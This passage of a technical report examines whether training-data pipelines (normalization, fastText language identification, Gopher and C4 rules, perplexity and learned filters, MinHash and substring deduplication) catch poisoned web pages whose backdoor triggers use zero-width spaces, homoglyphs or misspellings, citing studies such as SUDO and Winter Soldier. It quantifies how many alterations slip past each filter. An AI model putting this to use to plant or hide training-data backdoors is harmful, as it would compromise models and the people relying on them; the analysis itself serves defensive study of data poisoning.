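A cleaning program can reduce the damage by checking the characters around a joiner before deleting it. For identifiers such as usernames, Davis and Suignard allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. They allow either kind of joiner after a virama, the sign that suppresses a vowel in many Indic scripts. A dataset builder could apply these rules and add an exception for emoji. The program would then delete a joiner from the middle of an English word but keep the one in the Persian example.

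The rules still allow a joiner wherever one could be legitimate, even if the word doesn't need it. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without one. Excluding the unneeded joiners requires a stricter rule for each script, one that permits only the sequences that writers of the language actually use.

Converting homoglyphs can also damage legitimate text, because scientific writing puts Greek letters next to Latin ones and multilingual pages switch alphabets within a sentence. NFKC can even create mixed-alphabet words. It replaces the micro sign in "µm" (micrometers) with a Greek mu, so a program that looks for mixed alphabets may flag the unit. Davis and Suignard warn that checks based on Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes are likely to flag many legitimate strings.

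### Normalizing inputs when the model is in use

Normalization can also happen after training, when a model receives a prompt. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), Mady, Li and colleagues compared normalizing text at that point with normalizing it before training. They trained a classifier to detect AI-generated English text, including text altered to evade detection. Their normalization converted look-alike characters with a table, simplified punctuation, removed accents, deleted every format character and collapsed repeated spaces.

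They tried each combination of raw and normalized text in training and at inference, when the trained model processes new inputs. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts that the simpler version of the classifier caught, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

| Training text | Raw inputs | Normalized inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

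Normalizing the inputs improved the results whether the classifier was trained on raw or normalized text, but normalizing the training data made them worse for both kinds of input. Almost all of the difference came from two of the twelve types of attack, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. A classifier trained on normalized text and given raw inputs caught 11.05% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text instead raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and normalizing the inputs as well raised both to 96.98%.

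The loss came from the training data. Many of the altered texts were copies of clean texts in the same dataset, so normalization made them identical to the originals and deduplication then dropped them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained. The classifier was therefore never trained on the attacks it later had to recognize.

Each result comes from a single training run. When Mady and colleagues repeated one configuration with three random seeds, the scores varied by more than ten points, so the two-point gap in the right-hand column is weak evidence. The collapse on homoglyphs and zero-width spaces is much too large for variation between seeds to explain.

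The same mechanism helps defend against poison because a language model, unlike a detector, has no need to learn a response to altered text. If normalization turns a poisoned page into a copy of a clean one and deduplication removes it, the attack fails. But a real poison also carries a payload, so the normalized page would usually still differ from any clean page and stay in the dataset, though without its secret trigger.

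Normalizing inputs would matter most for a model that has already learned a trigger from raw text. If the trigger is "review" with a zero-width space, a program that deletes format characters from every prompt would pass the ordinary word to the model, which should then respond normally. The backdoor would still be in the model, but this trigger could no longer activate it. The detector study shows that normalization can reliably remove such characters from English inputs. It did not involve a backdoor, so whether the model would respond normally remains untested.

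The protection would also depend on normalizing everything the model reads. For an assistant, that includes web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which could contain a trigger. If the developer releases the model's weights, other people can run it without the normalization step. Even with that step, a misspelled trigger like "reveiw" would get through, because normalization doesn't correct spelling.

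This defense does very little harm to performance on ordinary English. Mady and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks without altered characters, and the main accuracy measures stayed the same to four decimal places. The same program would damage prompts written in Persian or Sinhala, so an operator would need the context rules for joiners here too.

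## Do language identification and quality filters reject altered documents?

Language identification and quality filters will rarely reject a fluent page over a few altered characters, because most of these filters score the page as a whole. A page that passes keeps its altered characters unless a rule deletes the line containing them. The filters are likely to reject a page only when alterations cover much of it or the payload is gibberish, and some gibberish still passes.

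### How fastText scores a page's language

FineWeb and Dolma 3 both identify languages with fastText, a text-classification library from Meta. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports keeping only pages with an English score of at least 0.65, about the same cutoff as Dolma 3's. Each page gets one score, and pages scoring 0.70 and 0.98 both pass.

The documentation for TigreGotico's *fastText lid.176*, a converted copy of Meta's 176-language model, sets out how the model computes the score:

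1. It splits the text into words.
2. It breaks each word into overlapping sequences of two, three and four characters, called n-grams.
3. It looks up a list of 16 numbers, called a vector, for each n-gram. Each of the 40,010 words in its vocabulary also has a vector of its own.
4. It averages all these vectors.
5. It converts the average into a probability for each language.

The n-grams make the model tolerant of spelling mistakes. It can represent a misspelled word by its parts even if the word is missing from the vocabulary, according to fastText's *Language identification* (2017).

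fastText marks the start and end of each word, so it treats "review" as eight characters and extracts 18 n-grams. The three alterations in the running example change between a third and two thirds of them.

| Version | Original n-grams lost | New n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space in the middle | 6 of 18 | 9 |
| Cyrillic "е" in place of one Latin "e" | 8 of 18 | 8 |
| "reveiw" | 11 of 18 | 11 |

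A five-letter word contributes 15 n-gram vectors and one whole-word vector, so the model averages about 8,000 vectors for a page of 500 such words. The misspelling can change most of that word's vectors, but it replaces at most 12 of the page's 8,000, or 0.15%.

A simplified calculation suggests that most of the page's 500 words would need a Cyrillic letter for the page to fail the filter. Suppose a classifier chooses only between English and Russian, and the logarithm of the odds of English, ln(p/(1−p)), is proportional to how strongly the average vector points to English. This logarithm is 3.89 at a score of 0.98 and 0.62 at a score of 0.65. If every altered n-gram points to Russian as strongly as the original pointed to English, altering a share *f* of the vectors multiplies the logarithm by 1−2*f*. The score then falls to 0.65 when *f* reaches about 42%. One Cyrillic letter changes roughly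 half of a word's vectors, so reaching that share would take a letter in most words. The real model has 176 languages and vectors of different lengths, so the share it requires could be quite different.

### How many alterations change the language label?

The most direct measurements use single sentences. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four language identifiers on 30,000 Czech, Slovak and English sentences, before and after randomly replacing letters with identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek ones. They measured accuracy by F1, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and equals 1 when there are none. Scores were almost perfect before the replacements. Afterwards, most systems stayed above 0.9 on Czech and Slovak, but OpenLID, which uses fastText's method, fell to 0.54 on English.

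Heavy use of homoglyphs can therefore make language identification fail, but Tichý and Libovický do not report what share of the letters they replaced. Their sentences averaged 14.5 words, so each altered letter counted for far more than it would in a 500-word page. They also scored only the top-ranked language, so a sentence that fastText labels English with a probability of 0.5 would be correct in their test, but FineWeb would reject it.

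The same test included visible changes. All four systems scored above 0.70 on English sentences with digits in place of letters, such as "n00b". When spaces separated all the letters, the fastText model scored 0.12 and the other three scored zero, because this spacing breaks up every n-gram.

*Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities* (2023) found that fastText becomes less accurate on minority languages such as Sorani and Sindhi as more of the letters come from a neighbouring language's alphabet.

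*Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) measured how well classifiers sort Greek papyri by type when the transcriptions contain errors. One n-gram classifier kept 90% of its original score until 12.5% of the characters were wrong, which would be 375 errors in a page of 3,000 characters. Replaced letters did more damage than inserted ones, since an insertion leaves all the original letters in place. Likewise, in the table for "review", the zero-width space removes six n-grams and the Cyrillic letter removes eight. The 12.5% threshold is only a rough guide here, because sorting papyri is a different task from language identification and the result may not carry over.

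Some programs do count misspellings. *FastSpell* (2024) describes a tool that separates similar languages, such as Czech and Slovak, by running fastText and then a spelling checker. The tool picks the language whose dictionary gives the lowest share of errors. "Reveiw" would be an error in most of the dictionaries, so it would hardly affect the choice.

### Rules that count words, symbols and lines

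The most widely copied rules come from Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind. FineWeb uses Gopher's original thresholds, and Dolma uses a close variant. FineWeb also uses most of C4's rules, plus three more. The table lists the main rules, taken from Penedo and colleagues; *AboutMe* (2024), a study of which web pages such filters remove; and *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites filled with machine-written text. The last column is worked out from the rules themselves.

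| Origin | Requirement | Alterations that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 50 to 100,000 words | none, if the words stay separate |
| Gopher | average word length of 3 to 10 characters | thousands of invisible characters |
| Gopher | at least 80% of words contain a letter | many "words" made only of invisible characters |
| Gopher | at least two stop words from a list of eight | changes to almost every stop word |
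| Gopher | less than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | none |
| C4 | each line ends in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark | an invisible character after the final mark, or a look-alike in its place |
| FineWeb | more than 12% of lines end in punctuation | the same changes in most lines |
| FineWeb | less than 10% of characters are in repeated lines | none |
| FineWeb | less than 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | none |

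None of these rules would reject the running example. The zero-width space raises the average word length by 0.002 characters, and the other two alterations don't change it. All three versions of "review" still contain letters. The page also contains dozens of stop words, so it would pass even if one were altered. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, explains that the stop-word rule is meant to catch gibberish, boilerplate and pages labeled with the wrong language.

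Whether a word-length rule rejects a page with added invisible characters depends on how the rule measures length. Adding 2,500 invisible characters to a 500-word page would raise its average word length from five characters to ten. They can all be in one place, so a single long payload could make the page fail Gopher's rule, which uses the mean. *AboutMe* notes that Dolma's version uses the median instead. One very long word barely moves a median, so the same page would pass unless the payload was spread over about half the words. Both rules work only if the filter counts invisible characters, so a pipeline that measures a cleaned working copy would miss the payload.

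C4's punctuation rule is the filter most sensitive to a single character, because it checks how each line ends. A zero-width space after the final period can make a line fail, since Python's standard function for trimming spaces doesn't remove it. C4 would then delete the line, along with any trigger in it, and keep the rest of the page. FineWeb left this rule out because it removed about 30% of the text. Its own punctuation rule removes a document only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.

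Other rules depend more directly on characters. By default, one filter in NVIDIA's NeMo Curator rejects a page if more than 25% of its characters are neither letters nor digits. A 3,000-character page with 500 spaces and 80 punctuation marks would fail after about 230 invisible characters were added if the filter counts spaces towards the 25%, or after about 900 if it doesn't.

*FLUX* (2026), another data pipeline, uses the same 25% limit and also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of the text. Altering many of a page's common words could bring it below that 20% minimum, although it would still easily pass Gopher's test. *The German Commons* (2025), a dataset with many scanned sources, rejects documents in which more than 10% of words have odd capitalization or more than 20% look like fragments. These rules target scanning errors and could also catch heavy misspelling, but one altered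 word in 500 is 0.2%, far below either limit.

Alterations can also help a page pass a filter. C4 discards any page that contains a word from its blocked list, but a blocked word no longer matches the list if a Cyrillic look-alike replaces one of its letters. A dataset builder can prevent this by checking a copy of the page with invisible characters deleted and look-alikes converted to the letters they resemble.

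### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives each one a probability *p* based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all tokens).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so random text scores high. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the usual method as scoring every text by perplexity and discarding the outliers. CCNet keeps web text that has low perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia. *SynthCoder* (2025) describes a recipe for code that discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest.

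A perplexity filter can in principle respond to all three alterations, because each one replaces a familiar word that fits the context with an unusual sequence of tokens. But perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so the effect shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose the altered word adds 30 to the negative sum of logarithms. In a page of 650 tokens, perplexity rises by a factor of e^(30/650), or about 5%. In a review of 25 tokens, the factor is e^(30/25), so perplexity more than triples. The filter is therefore much more likely to catch a trigger in a short fine-tuning example than in a full web page.

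A builder could instead score short passages and look for sudden jumps in the score. That would make a single altered word easier to detect, but it would also flag rare names, quotations in other languages and ordinary typos.

### Learned quality classifiers

A learned classifier estimates whether a page resembles examples of good text. DCLM-baseline uses a fastText classifier, which averages over the features of the whole page, as the language identifier does, so one altered word has little influence. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), DCLM-baseline's filtering and deduplication leave only 2.1% of the original pool, so most pages are removed whether or not anyone has altered them.

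FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb with educational pages. To select them, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings from a page's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a whole. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose predicted rating rounds to 3 or higher.

The embedding model, Snowflake's arctic-embed-m, descends from BERT. If it retains BERT's text cleaner, a zero-width space would not affect the score, but homoglyphs and misspellings would still reach the classifier. Many misspellings might lower the score by making a page look less educational. However, Llama 3 rated the page's content and was not asked to look for altered characters.

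### What happened to published poisoning attacks

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues tested whether filters separate poisoned text from clean text. They took three attacks that earlier research had shown to work on models and paired each poisoned document with its clean original. They then ran both versions through a sequence of individual filters and through reproductions of public pipelines. The table gives the difference in survival in percentage points. A negative number means the filters removed more of the poisoned documents.

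| Attack | How it works | Individual filters in sequence | Whole pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored reviews | a rare word in a movie review | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | altered code examples for a code-completion model | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | a trigger that makes a chat model answer harmful requests | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

All the differences are within 6.4 points, and some favour the poisoned documents. Poisoned SUDO documents passed Gopher's rules more often than clean ones because the attack replaces short refusals with longer, fluent answers. TrojanPuzzle raised the pass rate under Gopher's rules alone by 8.3 to 10.0 points because the added material makes short documents longer. The filters could not detect that the extra text was harmful.

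The poisoned reviews are the closest match to a character-level trigger, because a rare word, like a misspelling, is an unfamiliar string in an otherwise normal sentence. A perplexity filter caused the entire 3.4-point loss. Reproductions of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, which have no such filter, showed no difference between poisoned and clean reviews.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues report the differences but not the survival rates behind them. If a pipeline rejected nearly all the reviews, for example because they were too short, the difference would be close to zero whatever the trigger was. A test with full-length pages would be more convincing. Graf and colleagues came closer to that when they replaced ordinary comments on real web pages with poisoned ones and found no significant effect on extraction and quality filtering.

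None of these attacks used invisible characters or homoglyphs. The results suggest that filters pass documents containing a sparse trigger made of ordinary letters. We can only infer from how the filters work whether they would also pass documents containing zero-width spaces or Cyrillic letters. An experiment could easily test this by adding increasing numbers of each kind of character to the same pages and recording when each filter rejects them.

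### What the filters did respond to

Zhang and colleagues also tested page format. They copied the layout of a crawler trap, a website that serves crawlers endless generated pages, and filled it with text from a Markov generator. It picks each word based on the few words before it, so short phrases look normal but the whole makes no sense. They then changed one property of the pages at a time and measured how many pages survived cleaning.

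| Change to the pages | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Stop words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links per page instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Removing the period from the end of each paragraph had a far larger effect than any of the published attacks. Extra symbols and missing stop words made no difference under C4, which doesn't use Gopher's rules. C4's starting figure was lower because the generator had learned from 19th-century scientific prose about sexual selection, and C4's blocked-word list rejected about half the pages. DCLM-baseline's figures are zero because its classifier rejected every page that reached it in the original format.

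All these changes affect the whole page. Altering one letter in the middle of a paragraph does not change the punctuation, paragraph length, symbol count or links.

Rules of this kind also reject plenty of unaltered text. Gopher's requirement that 80% of words contain a letter caused 97.2% of the removals among documents from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text with deliberate errors. Most of those documents imitate technical manuals, which are full of numbers and symbols. An even smaller share of genuine technical documentation, 0.3%, survived FineWeb's pipeline.

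### A trigger in fluent text and a payload of gibberish

Whether a filter catches a poison depends much more on the surrounding text than on the trigger. If an attacker adds one altered word to a well-written article and follows it with a fluent false claim, every filter described above treats the page as an ordinary article. An attacker who wants the model to produce nonsense has to put nonsense on the page, which gives the filters much more abnormal text to detect.

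In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made poisons of the second kind by optimizing sequences of tokens to teach a model a secret response without containing it. The sequences look like random word fragments, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every one of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also say that a perplexity filter would easily remove the poisons, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poisons and no figure for ordinary text.

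Gibberish made of real words is harder to catch. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, pages from Nepenthes, a crawler trap with a Markov generator, passed Gopher's quality rules almost every time, because the generator reproduces the normal mix of word lengths and stop words. One such page reached the released FineWeb dataset after FineWeb's language filter gave it an English score of 0.985. A perplexity filter accepted only about 1% of Nepenthes pages, but it had to run after text extraction. With the HTML tags still in place, it accepted 68.1% of the pages from a generator trained on books, because tags are very predictable.

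Learned classifiers gave mixed results. DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected all the rebuilt trap pages in their original format. But when Zhang and colleagues applied it directly to the output of another trap, Iocaine, it rated 89.7% of the documents above its cutoff, even though they contained only titles, metadata and links. Earlier pipeline steps, mostly language identification, had to remove them. The classifier also accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's fluent but faulty text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

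An article with a payload of invisible characters looks normal to a reader, but its stored text contains a long sequence that no ordinary page has. A perplexity filter could detect the payload if its model receives the characters, and so could a limit on average word length or on characters that are neither letters nor digits. A classifier that deletes format characters from its input would score only the visible article. Deleting invisible characters from the stored text would remove the payload whether or not a filter detected it.

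## Does deduplication remove poisoned copies?

Deduplication removes most copies of a poisoned page if they are nearly identical, but it normally keeps one. Methods that compare whole documents don't remove a trigger that appears on many pages with otherwise different text. Methods that compare passages can, but only if the repeated text is long enough.

### Exact matches

The simplest method computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the language models trained on Dolma 3, reports that this step removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. Changing one character changes the hash, so none of the three altered versions of the example page would match the original. A hundred copies of one altered version would match each other, so the program would delete 99 of them.

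Exact-substring removal looks for repeated passages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, explains that the method joins all the text in the dataset and sorts every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. Sorting groups suffixes that start with the same passage, however far apart the copies were in the dataset. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that several dataset builders delete repeats of at least 50 tokens.

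An altered word only interrupts a match. If the example page has 650 tokens and the altered "review" is in the middle, the text on either side still matches the original in two runs of more than 300 tokens each. A program that deletes both runs from the altered page leaves little more than the altered word. If the attacker also added a payload, it stays too, because the original page doesn't contain it. Programs differ in which copies of a repeated passage they delete, so the original page might lose the text instead.

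C4 and Dolma also look for exact repeats in parts of documents. C4 compares windows of three lines, while Dolma compares documents and paragraphs using a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text already processed. One altered character prevents a match in any window or paragraph that contains it.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

MinHash tolerates small differences because it estimates how much two documents overlap. Penedo and colleagues used it for FineWeb with these settings:

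1. Split each page into overlapping five-word sequences, called shingles. A 500-word page has 496, or roughly 500.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every shingle, and record the smallest value that each function produces. These 112 numbers are the page's signature.
3. Divide the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers.
4. Treat two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

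The Jaccard similarity, *J*, measures the overlap between two pages. It is the number of shingles that both pages contain, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two pages combined. For any one hash function, the chance that both pages have the same smallest hash value is also *J*, because the shingle with the smallest value is in effect a random one from the combined set, and the pages' smallest values match if both pages contain that shingle.

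All eight numbers in a band therefore agree with probability *J*⁸, and no band agrees with probability (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴. The chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴.

An altered word belongs to up to five shingles. If alterations change *a* of a page's 500 shingles, the altered page and the original share 500 − *a* shingles and have 500 + *a* distinct ones between them, so

*J* = (500 − *a*)/(500 + *a*).

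Ten altered words, scattered so that no two fall in the same shingle, change 50 shingles. *J* is then 450/550, or 0.82, which gives a 96% chance of a match. The table also applies two stricter settings to the same values of *J*, one that the DCLM team tested and the one in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

| Altered words in 500 | *J* | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | DCLM test (93 bands of 15) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
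|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 43% | 19% | 13% |
| 30 | 0.54 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

More hashes make the cutoff sharper but require more computation and storage. Penedo and colleagues accepted less certain results near the cutoff to save both. RefinedWeb's shingles are built from tokens, so an altered word that splits into several tokens would lower *J* more than the table shows.

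All three kinds of alteration have about the same effect here, since any change to a word changes the hashes of the shingles that contain it. Shingle size matters more. NVIDIA's toolkit uses 24-character shingles by default instead of five-word ones. At that size, ten scattered replacements in a page of 3,000 characters affect about 240 shingles and give a *J* of 0.85, while thirty give 0.61.

Deduplication will almost certainly match a page with one altered word to its original. A match becomes unlikely only after dozens of alterations. A reader would easily notice that many misspellings, but not that many invisible characters or homoglyphs.

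### Hashing a working copy

If the deduplication program first deletes invisible characters from a working copy, a page with any number of added zero-width spaces has the same shingles as the original. Their similarity *J* is then 1, so they are certain to match. Without this step, thirty altered words would cut the chance of a match to 9%. FineWeb's text should already be free of zero-width spaces, because Trafilatura deletes format characters during extraction.

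The result depends on what the program deletes before comparing documents. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, published code that runs ftfy with NFC on each document before computing its MinHash signature. Since ftfy keeps the zero-width space, a poisoned copy containing that character would still differ from the original. The Rust library function described in Docs.rs' *text_collapse* removes whitespace, punctuation, marks and everything in Unicode's category C, which includes format characters, before similarity hashing. The text it prepares would therefore contain no zero-width spaces or variation selectors.

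Neither program would help with a Cyrillic "е" or a misspelling such as "reveiw". Thirty such words would still give a *J* of about 0.54. To match those pages with the original, a deduplication program would have to convert look-alike characters with a table and correct the spelling before hashing. A mistake would do less damage in a working copy than in the training text, but it could make two different pages appear to match.

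### Which copy stays?

A poisoned page can survive deduplication even when the program matches it to the original. FineWeb groups matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each at random. If a cluster contains one original and one altered copy, the altered copy stays half the time. With nine altered copies and one original, a poisoned page stays 90% of the time. A single altered copy of a widely republished news story would be much less likely to stay, because its cluster would contain many unaltered copies.

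If two altered pages each match the original, FineWeb puts all three in one cluster, even if the altered pages are too different to match each other. Including the clean original in the comparison can therefore help remove more altered copies.

Deduplicating each part of a dataset separately leaves more copies in than deduplicating the whole dataset at once. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 of their crawls, which removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. Models trained on the result performed little better than models trained on text without deduplication. In one crawl from 2013, the removed text was better than the text that remained. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which gave better results.

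A poisoned page that stays online can therefore enter FineWeb once for each crawl that captures it. Such repeats are common. When Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one document per web address across all the crawls, they lost 71.5% of the tokens. They rejected this method because it made the models worse.

Olmo 3's developers split the 12.7 billion remaining documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, which removed another 24%. If they assigned documents to parts at random, two near-identical pages would have a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part, and about 31 of a hundred slightly different copies of one page would survive this stage. The pipeline then removes repeated passages with a version of the substring method that tolerates small differences, which might catch some of the remaining copies.

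### Copies in a real crawl

*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides counts from Common Crawl for January to June 2026. Zhang and colleagues checked the archived pages from three websites that serve generated text to crawlers.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger's own crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The blogger's trap reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses, and one page appeared under 13 of them. Nepenthes serves different text at each address. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so exact deduplication would not remove any of its 14 documents, and a builder who identifies one poisoned document cannot use its hash to find the others.

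Near-duplicate removal had a larger effect on the blogger's pages. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of those pages, and all the losses came from this step. The contrast between reused and newly generated text is clear, but 14 documents are too few to estimate a general rate, and none of these sources used altered characters.

The reduction matters to an attacker because, in earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues, it took 250 poisoned documents to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. If all 250 were copies of one page in a single crawl, FineWeb's method would leave one.

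### A trigger shared by different pages

Suppose instead that 100 articles on different subjects all contain the same 20-word passage, with an altered "review" followed by a payload. Any two of these articles share 16 of their 984 distinct shingles, so *J* is 0.016. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that a given pair matches is less than one in ten trillion. Two articles of this length would have to share about 86% of their shingles to reach a *J* of 0.75, the similarity FineWeb targets.

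MinHash weights all shingles equally, so sixteen shingles with a strange spelling count the same as sixteen from a cookie notice. It does not check whether a rare string keeps appearing next to the same sentence. Semantic deduplication, which removes documents with very similar embeddings, has the same limitation. It might match a heavily misspelled article with its original, but it would not group articles on different subjects because of one shared word.

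Substring removal can find the shared passage because the rest of the page doesn't affect the comparison. But a 20-word passage has only about 26 tokens, below the usual threshold of 50. A long payload is easier to catch, especially one made of invisible characters. A tokenizer that splits a zero-width space into bytes uses three tokens for it, so a shared sequence of 17 zero-width spaces passes the threshold. C4's method could also remove the passage if it filled three lines and repeated exactly.

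Document-level deduplication leaves a lot of repetition in ordinary web text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) examined SlimPajama, a dataset whose builders had removed documents with a *J* above 0.8, based on 13-word shingles. This removed 49.6% of the data, but more than 700,000 sequences of text still appeared at least 1,000 times each, because documents that differ overall can contain the same passage.

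### What copyright traps show about repeated text

The most direct evidence that a model can learn from such repeats comes from copyright traps, unique sequences that writers hide in their work to check later whether a model trained on it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put traps into books in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They tested whether the model's predictions distinguished the traps from similar sequences it had never seen. They scored the test by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

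Traps of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times in a book, were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable. Among traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable sequences to 0.8 for unpredictable ones. Sequences of invisible characters are very hard for most models to predict, so a model might memorize them more readily, though Meeus and colleagues did not test any.

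All the copies of a trap were in the same book, so a method that compares whole documents would miss them, but one that removes repeated substrings would catch them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov and colleagues therefore tested slightly different copies. They fine-tuned the same model on 100 books, each with ten copies of its own 100-token trap, and replaced some tokens at random in nine of the ten.

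| Copies of the trap | AUC | Longest run shared by any two copies, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.59 | none |
| Ten, identical | 0.90 | 100 tokens |
| Ten, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 | 61 tokens |
| Ten, 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 | 42 tokens |
| Ten, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 | 14 tokens |

With eight replacements, the longest run of tokens the copies shared was usually too short for the 50-token rule to catch, yet the model memorized the trap almost as well as it did from identical copies. A model can therefore learn what two passages have in common even when their differences keep a program from matching them.

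The 2026 study measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorization compared with an exact one. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, a copy contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact one in Google's Gemma-2B and the open model GPT-Neo. When Shilov and colleagues inserted one random token after every 20, a copy contributed 0.83 times as much in GPT-Neo. An invisible character between two words resembles such an insertion, but one inside a word would also change that word's tokens, which is closer to a replacement.

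Deduplication at 50 tokens would leave many altered copies in SlimPajama. For a typical sequence with 1,000 exact copies, about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of the sequence would remain, and about 6,000 within 30 edits.

The repetition counts for traps cannot be used as estimates for poison, because a trap only has to make a known sequence slightly more predictable to the model, while a backdoor has to change the model's output after a trigger. The traps were also long passages in which most tokens stayed the same, whereas poisoned articles may share only a short trigger and payload.

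## What happened when marked text was run through whole pipelines?

When Li and colleagues put 130 invisible characters through reconstructions of six public pipelines, five pipelines removed none of them and the sixth removed seven. This result applies to text already extracted from its web page. FineWeb's extractor deletes nearly all of these characters, so the test overstates how many would reach FineWeb from a real page. Evidence on homoglyphs (look-alike characters) is more limited. Researchers have shown that models can learn them in pretraining, but they inserted them into text that was already clean.

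### Six reconstructed pipelines

Li and colleagues rebuilt the cleaning steps of C4, CCNet, Dolma, FineWeb, the Pile (an 800-gigabyte collection of varied text) and RedPajama (another open training dataset). They reused official code where they could, adapted it where necessary, and wrote missing functions from the papers' descriptions.

The researchers tested a single sentence from their experiments. They replaced either one kind of invisible character in it, or all its invisible characters, with each of the 130 characters in turn. Then they ran each version through the pipelines and counted the characters that disappeared.

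Only the Pile's pipeline removed any of the 130 characters: six deprecated formatting codes (U+206A to U+206F) and the byte order mark (U+FEFF). All seven are also on ftfy's deletion list, so this looks like routine removal of obsolete codes. Removing them can still break a long sequence. A sequence of ten characters drawn at random from the 130 has a (123/130)¹⁰, or about 57%, chance of containing none of the seven.

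The test measured whether the marked characters survived, not whether whole documents did. FineWeb's 50-word minimum would normally reject a single sentence, marked or not. Li and colleagues do not report how often a quality filter would drop marked text. They consider such a loss a good outcome for writers who don't want a model to train on their work, but for an attacker it is a failure.

The marked documents would also be easier for a filter to detect than a page with one altered word, because they repeat the mark about once every 32 tokens.

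### The conflict with Trafilatura

FineWeb's score of zero seems to contradict the source code of its extractor, Trafilatura. Trafilatura keeps only ten control and format characters, the control codes that count as whitespace, so it should delete at least 120 of the 130.

It is unclear from the published appendix whether any of the six reconstructions included an HTML extractor. The FineWeb reconstruction almost certainly began after extraction, because the count was zero and would have been at least 120 if the sentence had gone through Trafilatura's normal plain-text output.

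The two findings are therefore compatible. The table combines the evidence for a zero-width space on an ordinary web page.

| Pipeline | Characters removed in the test | Extraction step | Likely fate of the zero-width space |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0 | Trafilatura, which deletes it | very probably removed |
| C4 | 0 | full-page text, effect unknown | survives if extraction keeps it |
| CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma | 0 | effect unknown | survives if extraction keeps it |
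| The Pile | 7, not including this one | effect unknown | survives if extraction keeps it |

The conflict also exposes a weakness in the threat model, which allows for standard preprocessing but not for deliberate removal. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are "not robust to active Unicode filtering". Trafilatura's character test is both standard preprocessing and a Unicode filter, so a developer who chooses this extractor can destroy the marks without knowing they exist.

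The six-pipeline result applies more directly to text that was never a web page. Li and colleagues designed their method for fine-tuning and do not claim that it works in large-scale pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a model on plain-text documents may not run an extractor, in which case any invisible characters would stay in the text unless the company deliberately deleted them.

Several common cases remain untested. Li and colleagues used the original Dolma, not Dolma 3, and did not include DCLM or companies' private pipelines. They also did not test variation selectors, homoglyphs or misspellings, though the way the individual steps work suggests that most of these alterations should survive.

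### Homoglyphs as a watermark

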